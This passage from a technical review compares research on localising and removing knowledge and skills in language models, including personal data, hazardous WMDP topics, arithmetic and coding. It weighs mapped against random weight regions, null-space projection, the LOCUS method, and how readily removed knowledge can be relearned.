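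Lee and colleagues tested this with a more direct training target. They trained each layer's MLP outputs to match those of the reference model, rather than lowering the probability of the answers. The model could match the reference outputs about as well by changing random regions as by changing the oracle region.

### How other neurons can cancel an answer

The formula for an MLP's output, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, suggests why the random region worked. Suppose neuron 1 holds the fact that a fictional author was born in Lima. When the model is asked where she was born, neuron 1 responds with m₁ = 2. Its value vector adds 3 to the logit for "Lima" per unit of response, so the neuron contributes 6. Neuron 2, which lies outside the oracle region, responds to the same question with m₂ = 3 but adds nothing to that logit.

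A developer who knows the location can change v₁ so that it no longer favours "Lima", which brings the total to 0. A developer who can change only neuron 2 can get the same output by making v₂ subtract 2 per unit, since 6 − 6 = 0.

The two networks differ on other questions. If neuron 2 also responds to a question about the capital of Peru, the second network is now less likely to answer "Lima". The same is true of the first network if neuron 1 responds to that question and v₁ supported that answer. Which change does more collateral damage depends on what else each neuron does, which can't be determined from the location of the fact.

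The networks may also differ in how easily the fact returns. In the second network, v₁ is intact, so later training that disturbs neuron 2 could bring the answer back. Hong and colleagues found that value vectors often remain almost unchanged after unlearning, which makes this a real possibility, but Lee and colleagues did not test relearning.

### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, are more optimistic that knowing the location helps. They built models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters in which they knew which weights held personal data about invented people, then checked whether existing unlearning methods changed those weights.

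They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the weights, chosen individually at random. They excluded the input embeddings (the numbers that first represent each token), the normalisation layers and the last two layers of the transformer. Then they continued the models' original training on 4.3 billion tokens of general text, 1.4 billion tokens about the invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. General text could change any weight, while text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised enough of the data to be useful.

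Three of the groups supplied the forget set, so the oracle region covered 15% of the eligible weights. Boglioni and colleagues ran separate tests for email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, each with 100 people to forget and 100 to retain. The retain questions always asked for a different type of data from the forget questions, because some methods unlearned poorly when both asked for the same type. This makes it easier to remove the forget data without losing the retain data than it would be if one person wanted an email address removed and another wanted theirs kept.

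To measure localisation precision, they scored how much each weight had changed and calculated how often a random weight inside the oracle region scored higher than a random weight outside it. A precision of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They tried several ways of scoring the changes, such as by size or by whether the change reversed the earlier training, and reported the best result for each method.

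They compared four methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits the MLPs in five of the earlier layers. MemFlex, as used here, selects whole modules. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, can change any weight. OracleGrad is gradient difference restricted to the oracle region. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model. The forget and retain columns give the percentage of answer tokens the model got right.

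| Method | Localisation precision | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |

OracleGrad removed the most targeted information and preserved all the retained answers. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, SimNPO lowered the score by 18 points, while OracleGrad raised it by 2. The ARC-Easy scores change in steps of two points, which suggests a test of 50 questions, so small differences mean little. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of personal data, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5.

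Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the data. They trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, prompted it 200 times, and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their data leaked at least once. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked the least, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a lot. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, although SimNPO's precision was near chance. These two methods often leaked the same people's data, so some records may be harder to remove. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, an exception that Boglioni and colleagues do not explain.

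### What precision measures

OracleGrad had high precision because it could not change any weight outside the region. The other methods' low scores are harder to interpret because Boglioni and colleagues scattered the selected weights at random, so every large module contains about the same share of them. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole layers or modules, which cannot by itself raise precision above chance. They could do so only by changing the right weights within the modules they edit. Boglioni and colleagues also checked this and found no improvement.

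Low precision also did not always coincide with poor unlearning. In the larger model, MemFlex had a precision of 0.500, yet for email addresses it matched OracleGrad on the forget set (1.6% of tokens correct), the retain set (100%) and MMLU (a loss of 1.5 points). But on a finer measure, the probability of the full retained answers, MemFlex scored almost zero and OracleGrad 99.9%. MemFlex left the correct tokens ranked first but removed nearly all of the model's confidence in them.

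Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of targeting. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its loss, how many weights it can change, and which ones. The paper and its appendices report no results for gradient difference without the mask or with a random mask of the same size. In the smaller model, SimNPO also weighted its forget loss 300 times as heavily as its retain loss, compared with 5 times for OracleGrad. These ratios are not directly comparable because the losses are on different scales, but SimNPO's lower weight on retention may explain some of the damage it did.

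The missing test would apply gradient difference to the oracle region, to several random regions of the same size, and to all the weights, with equally careful tuning for each. If the random regions did as well as the oracle region, including at resisting relearning, the map would not have improved the removal.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
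|---|---|---|
| Oracle region | 10% of MLP value vectors | 15% of eligible weights, in attention and MLPs |
| How the knowledge got there | Brief training on the forget set at the end | Long training mixed with general text |
| Compared with | The same method on an equally large random region | Other methods, on other sets of weights |
| Measures | Forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention, weights changed, relearning |

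Lee and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about immediate collateral loss because only the location varies. Its results indicate that confining unlearning to the true location does not by itself protect other knowledge. OracleGrad's better results than SimNPO's on general tests are consistent with this, because OracleGrad could change only a fraction of the weights while SimNPO could change all of them.

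A random region could be just as good at suppressing an answer but worse at preventing relearning than a located one, as in the example of the two neurons. In that case both sets of results would be right. *LACUNA*'s results for email addresses suggest this, but those for phone and licence numbers do not, and it is hard to say more without the random mask.

The size of the region and the way the knowledge was added could also matter. Lee and colleagues' region holds about 2% of LLaMA's weights, all in one part of the MLPs, while *LACUNA*'s also includes weights in the attention heads. In *LACUNA*, the rest of the network kept training on general text while the personal data was trained into the selected weights, so other abilities had more opportunity to develop outside those weights. Lee and colleagues added the forget set last. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

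Both experiments probably make knowledge more local than it is in an ordinary model, where training on any text can change any weight. This should favour the oracle region, so its failure to beat random choice in Lee and colleagues' experiment is more striking. However, OracleGrad's success may not carry over to models whose knowledge is spread out.

### Choosing weights by the effect of changing them

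In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) separate the question of where a fact is stored from that of where it is best removed. They wrote synthetic facts into Qwen2.5-7B by one of two routes, changing either the model's existing weights or a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added alongside them. A localisation score almost perfectly identified which route had been used (0.981, on a scale where 0.5 is chance). They then unlearned 36 facts by NPO through each route, with about 6 million adjustable weights either way. LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. The route that had stored the fact was the better one for removing it in only 17 cases.

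The figure of 17 is close to chance, mostly because LoRA was so consistently the better removal route. If half the facts had entered by each route, a removal route that was almost always better would match the storage route about half the time. The experiment is good evidence that the best place to intervene can differ from the place of storage, but weaker evidence about choosing between two sets of ordinary weights.

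Qian and colleagues also compared such choices, and their results come closest to the control that *LACUNA* lacks. They tested ten selection methods, including random choice, with the same number of value vectors and the same unlearning loss, and scored each result as forgetting gained minus collateral damage. On a version of TOFU, with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, random choice beat seven of the other nine methods under both NPO and SimNPO. The methods it beat included MemFlex, WAGLE and one that selects by storage. This agrees well with Lee and colleagues' first experiment.

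By contrast, selection helped on *LACUNA*'s 7-billion-parameter model. Random choice scored 5.11 under NPO, against 5.84 for selection by storage and 6.54 for the best method. Under SimNPO, random choice came last, with 1.04 against 1.49 and 1.75. However, these methods chose whole value vectors, so they did not test *LACUNA*'s true mask, whose weights are scattered across all the vectors. The two comparisons also differ in model, data and training, so they don't show why selection helped in only one of them.

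The best selection method also depended on the unlearning loss. Projected Causal, a method based on causal interventions, ranked first under NPO and eighth under SimNPO. FILA, which looks for weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set, moved from eighth to second. A map that gives one location for a piece of knowledge, regardless of the unlearning method, cannot account for these reversals.

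Qian and colleagues' own method therefore ranks groups of weights by the predicted effect of the actual update:

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) ÷ (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted forgetting if only that group changes. R and P are the predicted damage to the retain set and to other protected behaviour, N is the change on neutral text, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The predictions use gradients, as attribution patching does. Suppose group A has F = 5 and R = 4, group B has F = 3 and R = 0.5, and both have P = 0 and N = 1. Ignoring ε, A scores 1 and B scores 2.5. A map of what the target depends on would favour A, but this score favours B because changing B should do less harm.

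This method is closer to the surgeon's practice of mapping what to spare. On *LACUNA*'s model, it scored 4.19 averaged over NPO and SimNPO, compared with 3.66 for selection by storage and 3.07 for random choice. MemFlex scored 4.06, too close for the difference to be reliable. On TOFU, the method beat random choice by only 0.003 under NPO and 0.002 under SimNPO. Updating the selection near the end of unlearning added little in either setting.

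With gradient difference as the loss, several simpler methods did better than this one on *LACUNA*'s model, mainly because of their results on birth cities. Projected Causal led the updated version by 28 points on birth cities but by less than one point on phone and licence numbers, and it trailed by less than one point on email addresses. When Qian and colleagues repeated the test without birth cities, which of the two had the higher average depended on the set of random seeds.

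## Removing the mapped knowledge

A developer who has mapped a capability can set the mapped components to zero, project a direction out of their weights, or retrain only those weights. The best place to change the network depends partly on how the developer changes it, as Qian and colleagues found when they switched from one unlearning loss to another.

### Zeroing, projecting and retraining

A hypothetical neuron multiplies its two inputs by the weights W = (4, 2) and adds the results. A dangerous question produces the input (1, 1), so the neuron outputs 4 + 2 = 6. A harmless question that the developer wants to protect produces (1, 0), and a question that nobody has thought to test produces (0, 1). The table gives the neuron's output after each kind of cut.

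| Cut | New weights | Dangerous question | Harmless question | Untested question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Set the neuron to zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Project out the direction (0, 1) | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Retrain the second weight | (4, −4) | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Zeroing a neuron takes no training, but it removes everything the neuron does, and the sudden change may disrupt later layers. Developers can limit the damage by zeroing individual weights inside a component instead of the whole component.

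Projection removes a layer's response to one direction and keeps its response to every direction at right angles to it. For a layer with weights W,

W′ = W(I − qqᵀ)

where q is the direction, scaled to length 1, and I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave W unchanged. Multiplying an input by qqᵀ picks out the part that lies along q, so the new weights ignore that part. In the example, this protects the harmless question completely but lowers the dangerous output only from 6 to 4, because the two questions share the first number.

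Retraining can remove more. The developer computes the gradient g of a forgetting loss and applies it only to the mapped weights:

W′ = W − η(M ⊙ g)

Here η is the step size, M has a 1 for each mapped weight and a 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. In the example, training the second weight down to −4 cancels the dangerous output and leaves the harmless one unchanged. But it also changes the untested output by 6, three times as much as either of the other cuts.

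### Protecting the directions that other knowledge uses

The harmless question survived retraining because it does not use the second weight. Null-space methods look for changes with this property in a real layer. The developer runs the network on knowledge worth keeping and stores the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K₀. If a change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer's output on all of those inputs stays exactly the same. The directions that none of the stored inputs use make up the null space.

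Of the methods discussed here, this one comes closest to the surgeon's map of what to spare. The developer runs the model on examples of the abilities worth keeping, identifies the directions they use, and keeps the edit out of those directions. Gradient difference also uses examples of what to keep, but it only penalises worse performance on them, and a strong enough forgetting loss can outweigh that penalty.

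*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a null-space method to rewrite facts. It estimates K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia, then finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the sampled facts use it. Few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as free. The free directions form the columns of a matrix U, and P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of an input that lies along them. AlphaEdit then adds ΔP to the weights instead of Δ.

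Protecting the retained knowledge can do more damage elsewhere when the target overlaps with it. Suppose the dangerous question produced (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1), giving an output of 4.2. To cancel that output without changing the first weight, the developer would have to lower the second weight from 2 to −40, and the untested output would also fall from 2 to −40. If the dangerous question produced (1, 0), no change that left the first weight alone could affect it. AlphaEdit penalises large changes, so with (1, 0.1) it would leave some of the old output in place.

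Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit by changing 2,000 facts in LLaMA3-8B. The network then preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time, and its scores on six general language tests held up even after 3,000 edits. Its score on neighbouring facts, which should have stayed the same, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that penalises changes to the retained outputs without ruling them out, the score fell to 51.6%. AlphaEdit's projection therefore protected neighbouring facts better than MEMIT's penalty, but only partly. The mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and a neighbour of an edited fact may use directions that the sample does not. This may also explain why AlphaEdit lost so many of the retained answers in *LACUNA*.

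Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. After 5,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B preferred the new answer over the old one only 49% of the time, which is about chance. By 10,000 edits, its MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. They suggest that the edits may use up the free directions. But GPT-J also fell to 48% at 5,000 edits and then returned to 98% by 10,000, and they cannot say whether that recovery is real. They also found that the edited networks wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, and could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

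The method also worked badly on Gemma-2-2B. The network preferred the new answer only 45% of the time, and the score on neighbouring facts fell from 86% to 55%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is a normalisation step Gemma 2 applies after each MLP, which rescales the edit in a way the formula does not account for.

In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same protection to unlearning. They estimate the directions that carry most of the activity on the retain set and train only through the others. They also train the network to give a prepared safe reply to each forget-set question. In Zephyr-7B, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.6% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. On harmless subjects close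 to the target, such as college biology and genetics, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 63.9%. For cybersecurity, accuracy in neighbouring subjects fell more, from 55.3% to 52.3%.

Most of the comparison methods had reduced the network to near-guessing on MMLU, so outperforming them is weak evidence for the method. Tests on TOFU with parts of the method removed are more informative. The full method scored 0.963 for overlap with the correct retained answers and 0.686 for model utility. Without the projection, the scores were 0.902 and 0.612. With the projection but without the loss on retained examples, they fell to 0.297 and zero. Protecting directions with the projection helped, but ordinary training on the retain set preserved much more of the network's performance.

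### Changing the lookup or the answer

A developer who protects retained directions still has to decide which stage of a computation to change. Guo and colleagues suspected that output-based maps, such as causal tracing, find the later components that extract a fact but miss the MLP layers that look it up. If training changes only the later components, the network still looks up the fact, and a differently worded question may retrieve it through other components.

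Guo and colleagues tested mapping before removal on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For sports facts, they used a probe to locate the lookup in the MLPs of layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models. A second dataset, CounterFact, has too many possible answers for that probe, so they used path patching twice, first to find the components that act directly on the answer and then to find the MLPs that feed into those components.

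They gave the lookup map, the output-based maps and a random region the same number of parameters. Then they retrained only the selected weights, with separate losses for forgetting, for retaining other facts and for general text. The table shows accuracy after they tried to make a model forget every basketball player's sport.

| Weights retrained | Basketball players, original wording | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
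|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random region | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole network | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The lookup map and attribution patching produced almost the same forgetting on the original wording, so their other scores are fair to compare. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the network edited by attribution patching still got 76.7% right, against 11.0% for the one edited in the lookup layers. Side effects differed much less, with all six MMLU scores within two points of each other. Changing the whole network did only slightly more damage than changing the lookup layers.

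The 11.0% does not show that the knowledge was gone. The question offered four sports, so random guessing would produce "basketball" about a quarter of the time, and this network picked it less often. Because none of the other athletes played basketball, a network could do well in the first three columns by never answering "basketball", while still storing who plays it.

In a second task, which avoids that problem, Guo and colleagues taught the models a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes chosen from all three sports in the data. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over usefully to multiple-choice questions, leading the other methods by more than 40% in how often the models chose the new answer. On CounterFact, these edits also led on multiple-choice questions and disturbed neighbouring facts slightly less than the other edits did.

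Guo and colleagues found the same result when, instead of retraining the weights, they trained a mask to choose which ones to set to zero. With masks of equal size, forgetting again carried over best to multiple-choice questions when the mask covered the lookup layers. On CounterFact, the mask based on attribution patching removed 0.60% of the weights in the heads that extract answers but only 0.12% of those in the lookup layers, which supports their explanation.

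To test relearning, the researchers retrained the edited networks on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the lost answers came back after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so the 20% is no sign that the knowledge returned. But edits to random regions, all the MLPs or the whole network resisted relearning nearly as well as edits to the lookup layers. The experiment is therefore good evidence against editing the extraction stage, but much weaker evidence that a developer needs to find the lookup stage to prevent relearning. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the answers came back after any of the edits, so that test did not distinguish the methods.

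The random region in the table is a poor control because training it removed hardly any knowledge. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for only three of the methods of choosing weights. For the random region they reused causal tracing's rate, although they report that the best rate varies a lot between methods. They used a better control in the editing tasks, retraining randomly chosen MLPs with the same settings as the lookup layers. Retraining the lookup layers still gave better results on multiple-choice questions.

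That advantage doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that targeting the true location worked no better than targeting a random one. They measured forgetting and retention, but not whether the forgetting carried over to a new question format.

### LOCUS from map to cut

Das and Roy's method, LOCUS, applies patching, projection and masked retraining in turn. They tested it on WMDP's biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions in Qwen3-8B and two smaller models. For each subject, they used 20% of the questions to make the map, 30% to find directions, 30% for retraining and 20% for the final test.

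The map comes from patching in both directions between dangerous questions and harmless versions that a language model writes. Das and Roy use 128 pairs and score each run by

s = logit of the right answer − average logit of the three wrong answers

The method gives equal weight to the fall in s after noising and the rise in s after denoising. It keeps the top 20% of layers, then the top 20% of attention and MLP blocks in those layers, then the top 20% of weight matrices in those blocks. Within the remaining matrices, it marks the 1% of weights whose removal should affect the capability most, according to a gradient estimate.

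The next stage looks for directions. For each pair of questions, Das and Roy subtract the harmless activation from the dangerous one at the input to a selected matrix, which gives a difference δ. They combine the differences from N pairs into

C = (δ₁δ₁ᵀ + δ₂δ₂ᵀ + … + δ_Nδ_Nᵀ) ÷ N

The eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which dangerous and harmless questions differ most, and together they span the capability subspace. When Das and Roy increased the number of directions from one to eight, WMDP accuracy fell from about 52% to 41%. Doubling the number to 16 lowered accuracy by only one more point.

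They find a second set of directions, the utility subspace, from harmless text at the same point in the network. The overlap between the two is

Ω = average of cos²θ

where the θ's are the angles between matched directions in the two subspaces. If Ω is 0, the capability uses none of the utility directions, and if it is 1, the capability lies entirely within them. Across the three models and three subjects, Ω ranged from about 0.19 to 0.32.

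In a two-dimensional example of such an overlap, the utility direction is (1, 0) and the capability direction is (0.5, 0.87), so cos θ is 0.5 and Ω is 0.25. LOCUS subtracts the shared part from the capability direction, which leaves (0, 0.87), scales that to (0, 1), and projects it out of the weights. With invented weights of (4, 2), the response to the utility direction stays at 4, and the response to the capability direction falls from 3.7 to 2. The remaining 2 comes from the part that the capability direction shares with utility.

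Retraining then tries to remove the remainder in 100 steps. At each step, LOCUS computes the forgetting gradient, subtracts the part that lies along gradients from harmless text, and applies the result only to the marked weights. The mask can undo some of the protection. For example, a change of (1, −1) is at right angles to a harmless gradient of (1, 1), but if the mask blocks the second weight, the change becomes (1, 0), which is no longer at right angles to that gradient. Das and Roy measured this leftover alignment on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen, it averaged only 0.028.

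The 1% limit applies only to this retraining. The earlier projection can change every weight in a selected matrix, so the whole edit is much less sparse than the 1% suggests.

### What LOCUS removed and what it cost

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. WMDP accuracy is the average over the three subjects, and utility is the average share of its original performance that the network kept on five general tests, including MMLU.

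| Method | WMDP accuracy | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 39.8% | 87.4% |
| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Method working on activations | 42.9% | 94.0% |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy. The network had scored 37 points above that, and LOCUS removed about 23 of those points, leaving 14. Gradient ascent brought accuracy to within a point of the LOCUS result, but LOCUS kept 8.4 points more utility at this nearly equal level of forgetting. In the smaller models, at similar levels of forgetting, LOCUS kept 8.3 points more utility in Gemma-3-4B-IT and 7.4 points more in Phi-4-mini-instruct.

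Das and Roy removed each subject from a separate copy of the network. Removing biology lowered the biology score from 64.8% to 37.8%, but lowered cybersecurity by only 0.5 points and chemistry by 0.6. This is good evidence that the removal was selective among the dangerous subjects. However, they did not remove all three from a single network, and the general tests give only overall scores, which could hide a loss in harmless biology.

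Retraining a larger share of the weights brought diminishing returns. Retraining 0.1% of the weights in the selected matrices resulted in a WMDP accuracy of 53.7%. At 1%, accuracy was 41.2% and the network retained 96.1% of its utility. Going from 1% to 5% lowered accuracy by another 2.4 points, to 38.8%, and retained utility by 4.3 points, to 91.8%.

These figures do not fit well with the main result. LOCUS normally retrains 1% of the marked matrices, yet the 38.9% in the table matches the forgetting from the 5% edit, while the 95.8% is close to the utility from the 1% edit. Different projection settings could account for this mismatch, but Das and Roy do not explain it. The 87.4% for gradient ascent is also doubtful. That network kept 83% to 86% of its original performance on the four tests scored by accuracy, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose by 76%. Das and Roy's formula gives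 an average of about 79% for these results. Correcting the figure would make LOCUS look better, but there is reason to wait for a replication because the central comparison contains two inconsistencies and no code was released with the paper.

The complete LOCUS run on Qwen took 32.5 minutes on one graphics processor, including 14.2 minutes for mapping. Even with mapping, it was faster than unrestricted training by gradient ascent, which took 42.5 minutes. The activation-based method, which does no mapping, took 18.2 minutes and came within two points of LOCUS on utility, with four points less forgetting.

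LOCUS also slowed relearning without preventing it. Das and Roy trained the unlearned networks on 100 further biology questions. After 25 steps, Qwen's biology accuracy had risen from 37.8% to 44.5% with LOCUS, and from 38.9% to 61.0% with gradient ascent. After 100 steps it was 58.4% with LOCUS, not far below the original 64.8%. A hundred questions are too few to teach a whole field, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the network. Before this training, linear probes on the middle layers had recovered the right answer only about 31.5% of the time, a result that could easily be mistaken for near-complete removal.

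### Random regions of the same size

LOCUS differs from gradient ascent in its loss, projection and safeguards as well as its map, so comparing them cannot show what the map contributed. Das and Roy ran a random-region control, making the same cut in an equal number of randomly chosen modules. Cutting the mapped modules generally caused much more forgetting when the number of modules was small, and the gap narrowed as the number grew. But they report only forgetting for this control. Cutting random modules may cause less damage as well as less forgetting, so without utility scores at equal forgetting, the control cannot show whether the map reduces collateral loss.

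In a closer test, they replaced the mapped modules with what they call a non-specific set, keeping the rest of LOCUS and the size of the cut the same. This version had a worse balance between forgetting and utility than any other they tried, in all three models. The result supports the map, although they do not describe how they chose the replacement modules. Steering the updates away from utility directions made a small difference by comparison. At about 43% WMDP accuracy, it raised the utility kept from 94.8% to 95.7%, and the gain grew with stronger forgetting.

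*Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also reports utility for a random region. The researchers tried to remove facts about particular people from models that take both images and text, without using a retain set. Causal tracing pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers. To check whether those layers store the facts or only pass them on, the researchers copied MLP weights from a model that could supply the facts into one that could not. This had about 80% of the effect of copying the MLP and attention weights together.

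They then trained equally large sets of MLP layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with NPO. Before unlearning, the model answered 84.0% of the forget questions and 83.4% of the retain questions correctly.

| MLP layers trained | Forget questions correct | Retain questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tracing effect | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| Middle tracing effect | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Lowest tracing effect | 16.0% | 17.2% |
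| Random | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Training the mapped layers caused more forgetting and better retention than training the middle-ranked ones, as a useful map should. The random layers look far worse, but that comparison is less reliable. Training the attention and MLP weights in every layer with the same loss left 73.5% of the retain questions correct, so training layers outside the map cannot alone explain the collapse. The random set may have contained particularly sensitive layers, or the training may have been too strong for it. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not stop the runs at equal forgetting, so stopping the random-layer run earlier might have left retention much higher.

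Their final method, PAVA, also trains the model to keep describing visible details, such as clothing and hair colour, in the same photographs. It lowered the forget score to 36.0% and kept the retain score at 74.9%. When they retrained the model on some of the forgotten people, its accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 8.7 points after ordinary NPO. They did not include the random layers in that test, but the model had already collapsed there, so the result would have been hard to interpret.

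## Removing whole skills: arithmetic, language and coding

Developers can list the facts a network should forget, but a skill such as arithmetic or coding covers too many problems to list. The forget set for a skill is therefore only a sample, and the removal has succeeded only if the network also fails on problems of the same kind outside the sample.

Skills also have parts. To solve a word problem, a network has to read the question, plan the steps and do the sums, and almost everything else it does also requires reading. A single fact is easier to isolate. A network that loses someone's birthplace can still answer questions about that birthplace if the user supplies it in the prompt.

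Relearning is harder to interpret for skills than for facts. Deeb and Roger's test does not carry over to arithmetic, because practice on some sums should improve performance on others even in a network that never had the skill. It would be fairer to compare how quickly such a network and one with the skill removed learn arithmetic, but this would require training a large model on text with no arithmetic.

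### Subtracting what other abilities need

An early attempt to cut out a skill comes from Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*. They tried to remove coding from several families of small models while keeping general text. Ignoring the sign of each activation, they scored every neuron by

score = average activation on code ÷ (average activation on general text + ε)

where ε is again a small constant. Suppose one neuron averages 0.9 on code and 0.3 on general text, and another averages 2.0 and 1.8. The first scores 3 and the second about 1.1, so the first goes first, although the second responds more strongly to code. They deleted the top-scoring 2% of MLP neurons, recalculated the scores because other neurons can take over the work, and repeated this up to 50 times.

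Pruning OPT-6.7B to remove its coding ability reduced next-token accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. Further pruning brought these losses to 80% and 20%. Coding was therefore partly separable, but removing most of it also caused a considerable loss on general text. When Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the task, removing general text and keeping code, some of their methods for scoring attention neurons did worse than a baseline that pruned neurons at random.

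Predicting code also differs from writing a working program. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether they removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted like code. They did not test relearning because of the cost.

Selecting neurons by a ratio of activations can also fail to spare those that the whole model depends on. In a separate experiment on toxic comments, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in LLaMA 2 7B, and its MMLU score fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second cut of the same size, the score could drop to zero. They suspect that the second cut included a few neurons with very large activations.

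In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied individual weights in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each weight's size by the strength of the input it receives, then summed the results over 500 maths problems to give the weight a score. They scored the weights again on 500 examples from a non-maths test, either MMLU or the reading comprehension test RACE. They then set to zero the weights that were in the top K% for maths but not in the top K% for the other test.

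In Llama 3.2 1B, the best results came with K at 15%. After the discarding step, only 1.5% of the model's weights were left to cut when MMLU was the other test, and 1.8% when it was RACE. So more than four-fifths of the weights that mattered most for maths were also among the most important for the other test.

Cutting the remaining weights removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve the school maths word problems in GSM8K. Scores on RACE (reading) and MMLU (general knowledge) fell about as much as they did when Christ and colleagues zeroed an equal number of random weights. When they skipped the discarding step, the cut destroyed reading and general knowledge as well as maths. The two cuts were not matched for size, but the contrast is still good evidence for mapping what to spare as well as what to remove.

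The pruned models also failed on three maths tests that weren't used to make the map, but mostly kept their scores on five tests of language and everyday reasoning. Maps made from two random samples of at least 100 examples agreed on about 95% of the weights. These weights were spread almost evenly through the layers, so the skill, though separable, had no single location comparable to a speech area in the brain.

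It is less certain that the cut removed only maths. Afterwards, Llama's answer to a GSM8K problem was incoherent, while its answers to RACE and MMLU questions still made sense. GSM8K requires a worked solution, but most of the tests of retained ability are multiple choice, so a loss of the ability to write long, step-by-step answers on other subjects could have gone unnoticed.

### Language units

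Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localiser, a short test in which the person reads sentences and lists of non-words in a brain scanner. Areas that respond more to the sentences count as language areas. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave the same test to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words. They defined a unit as one of the numbers that a layer outputs for each token. LLaMA-3-8B has 131,072 units across its layers. They ranked the units by how reliably each was more active on sentences than on non-words, then ablated the top-ranked 0.125% to 1% in ten models.

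Even the smallest cut, about 160 units in a model of that size, lowered scores on three sets of language tests. The average effect was 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% of its units cut, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". When random units were cut instead, it still completed the sentence correctly. Random units control for the number of units cut but not for how active they are, so a control also matched for activity would be more convincing.

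Researchers have also located narrower parts of language. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), ablating neurons linked to verbs in Llama 3 changed the part of speech 46.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for random neurons.

Finding a model's language units does not let a developer remove language alone. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without these units cannot understand its input, so it cannot do any task posed in words, and every other skill they could test depends on language. A person with aphasia, by contrast, can often still do sums, and an examiner can test this without words.

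The same approach worked less well for other skills. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Ablating the top 1% of units hurt performance on difficult maths problems more than random ablation in only three of ten models. For reasoning about other people's beliefs, the figure was four of ten. The maths result may reflect a poor map, because the comparison largely misses units used for both hard and easy sums. Christ and colleagues instead compared maths with other subjects and found separable weights in models of similar size.

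### Arithmetic lost along with memorised text

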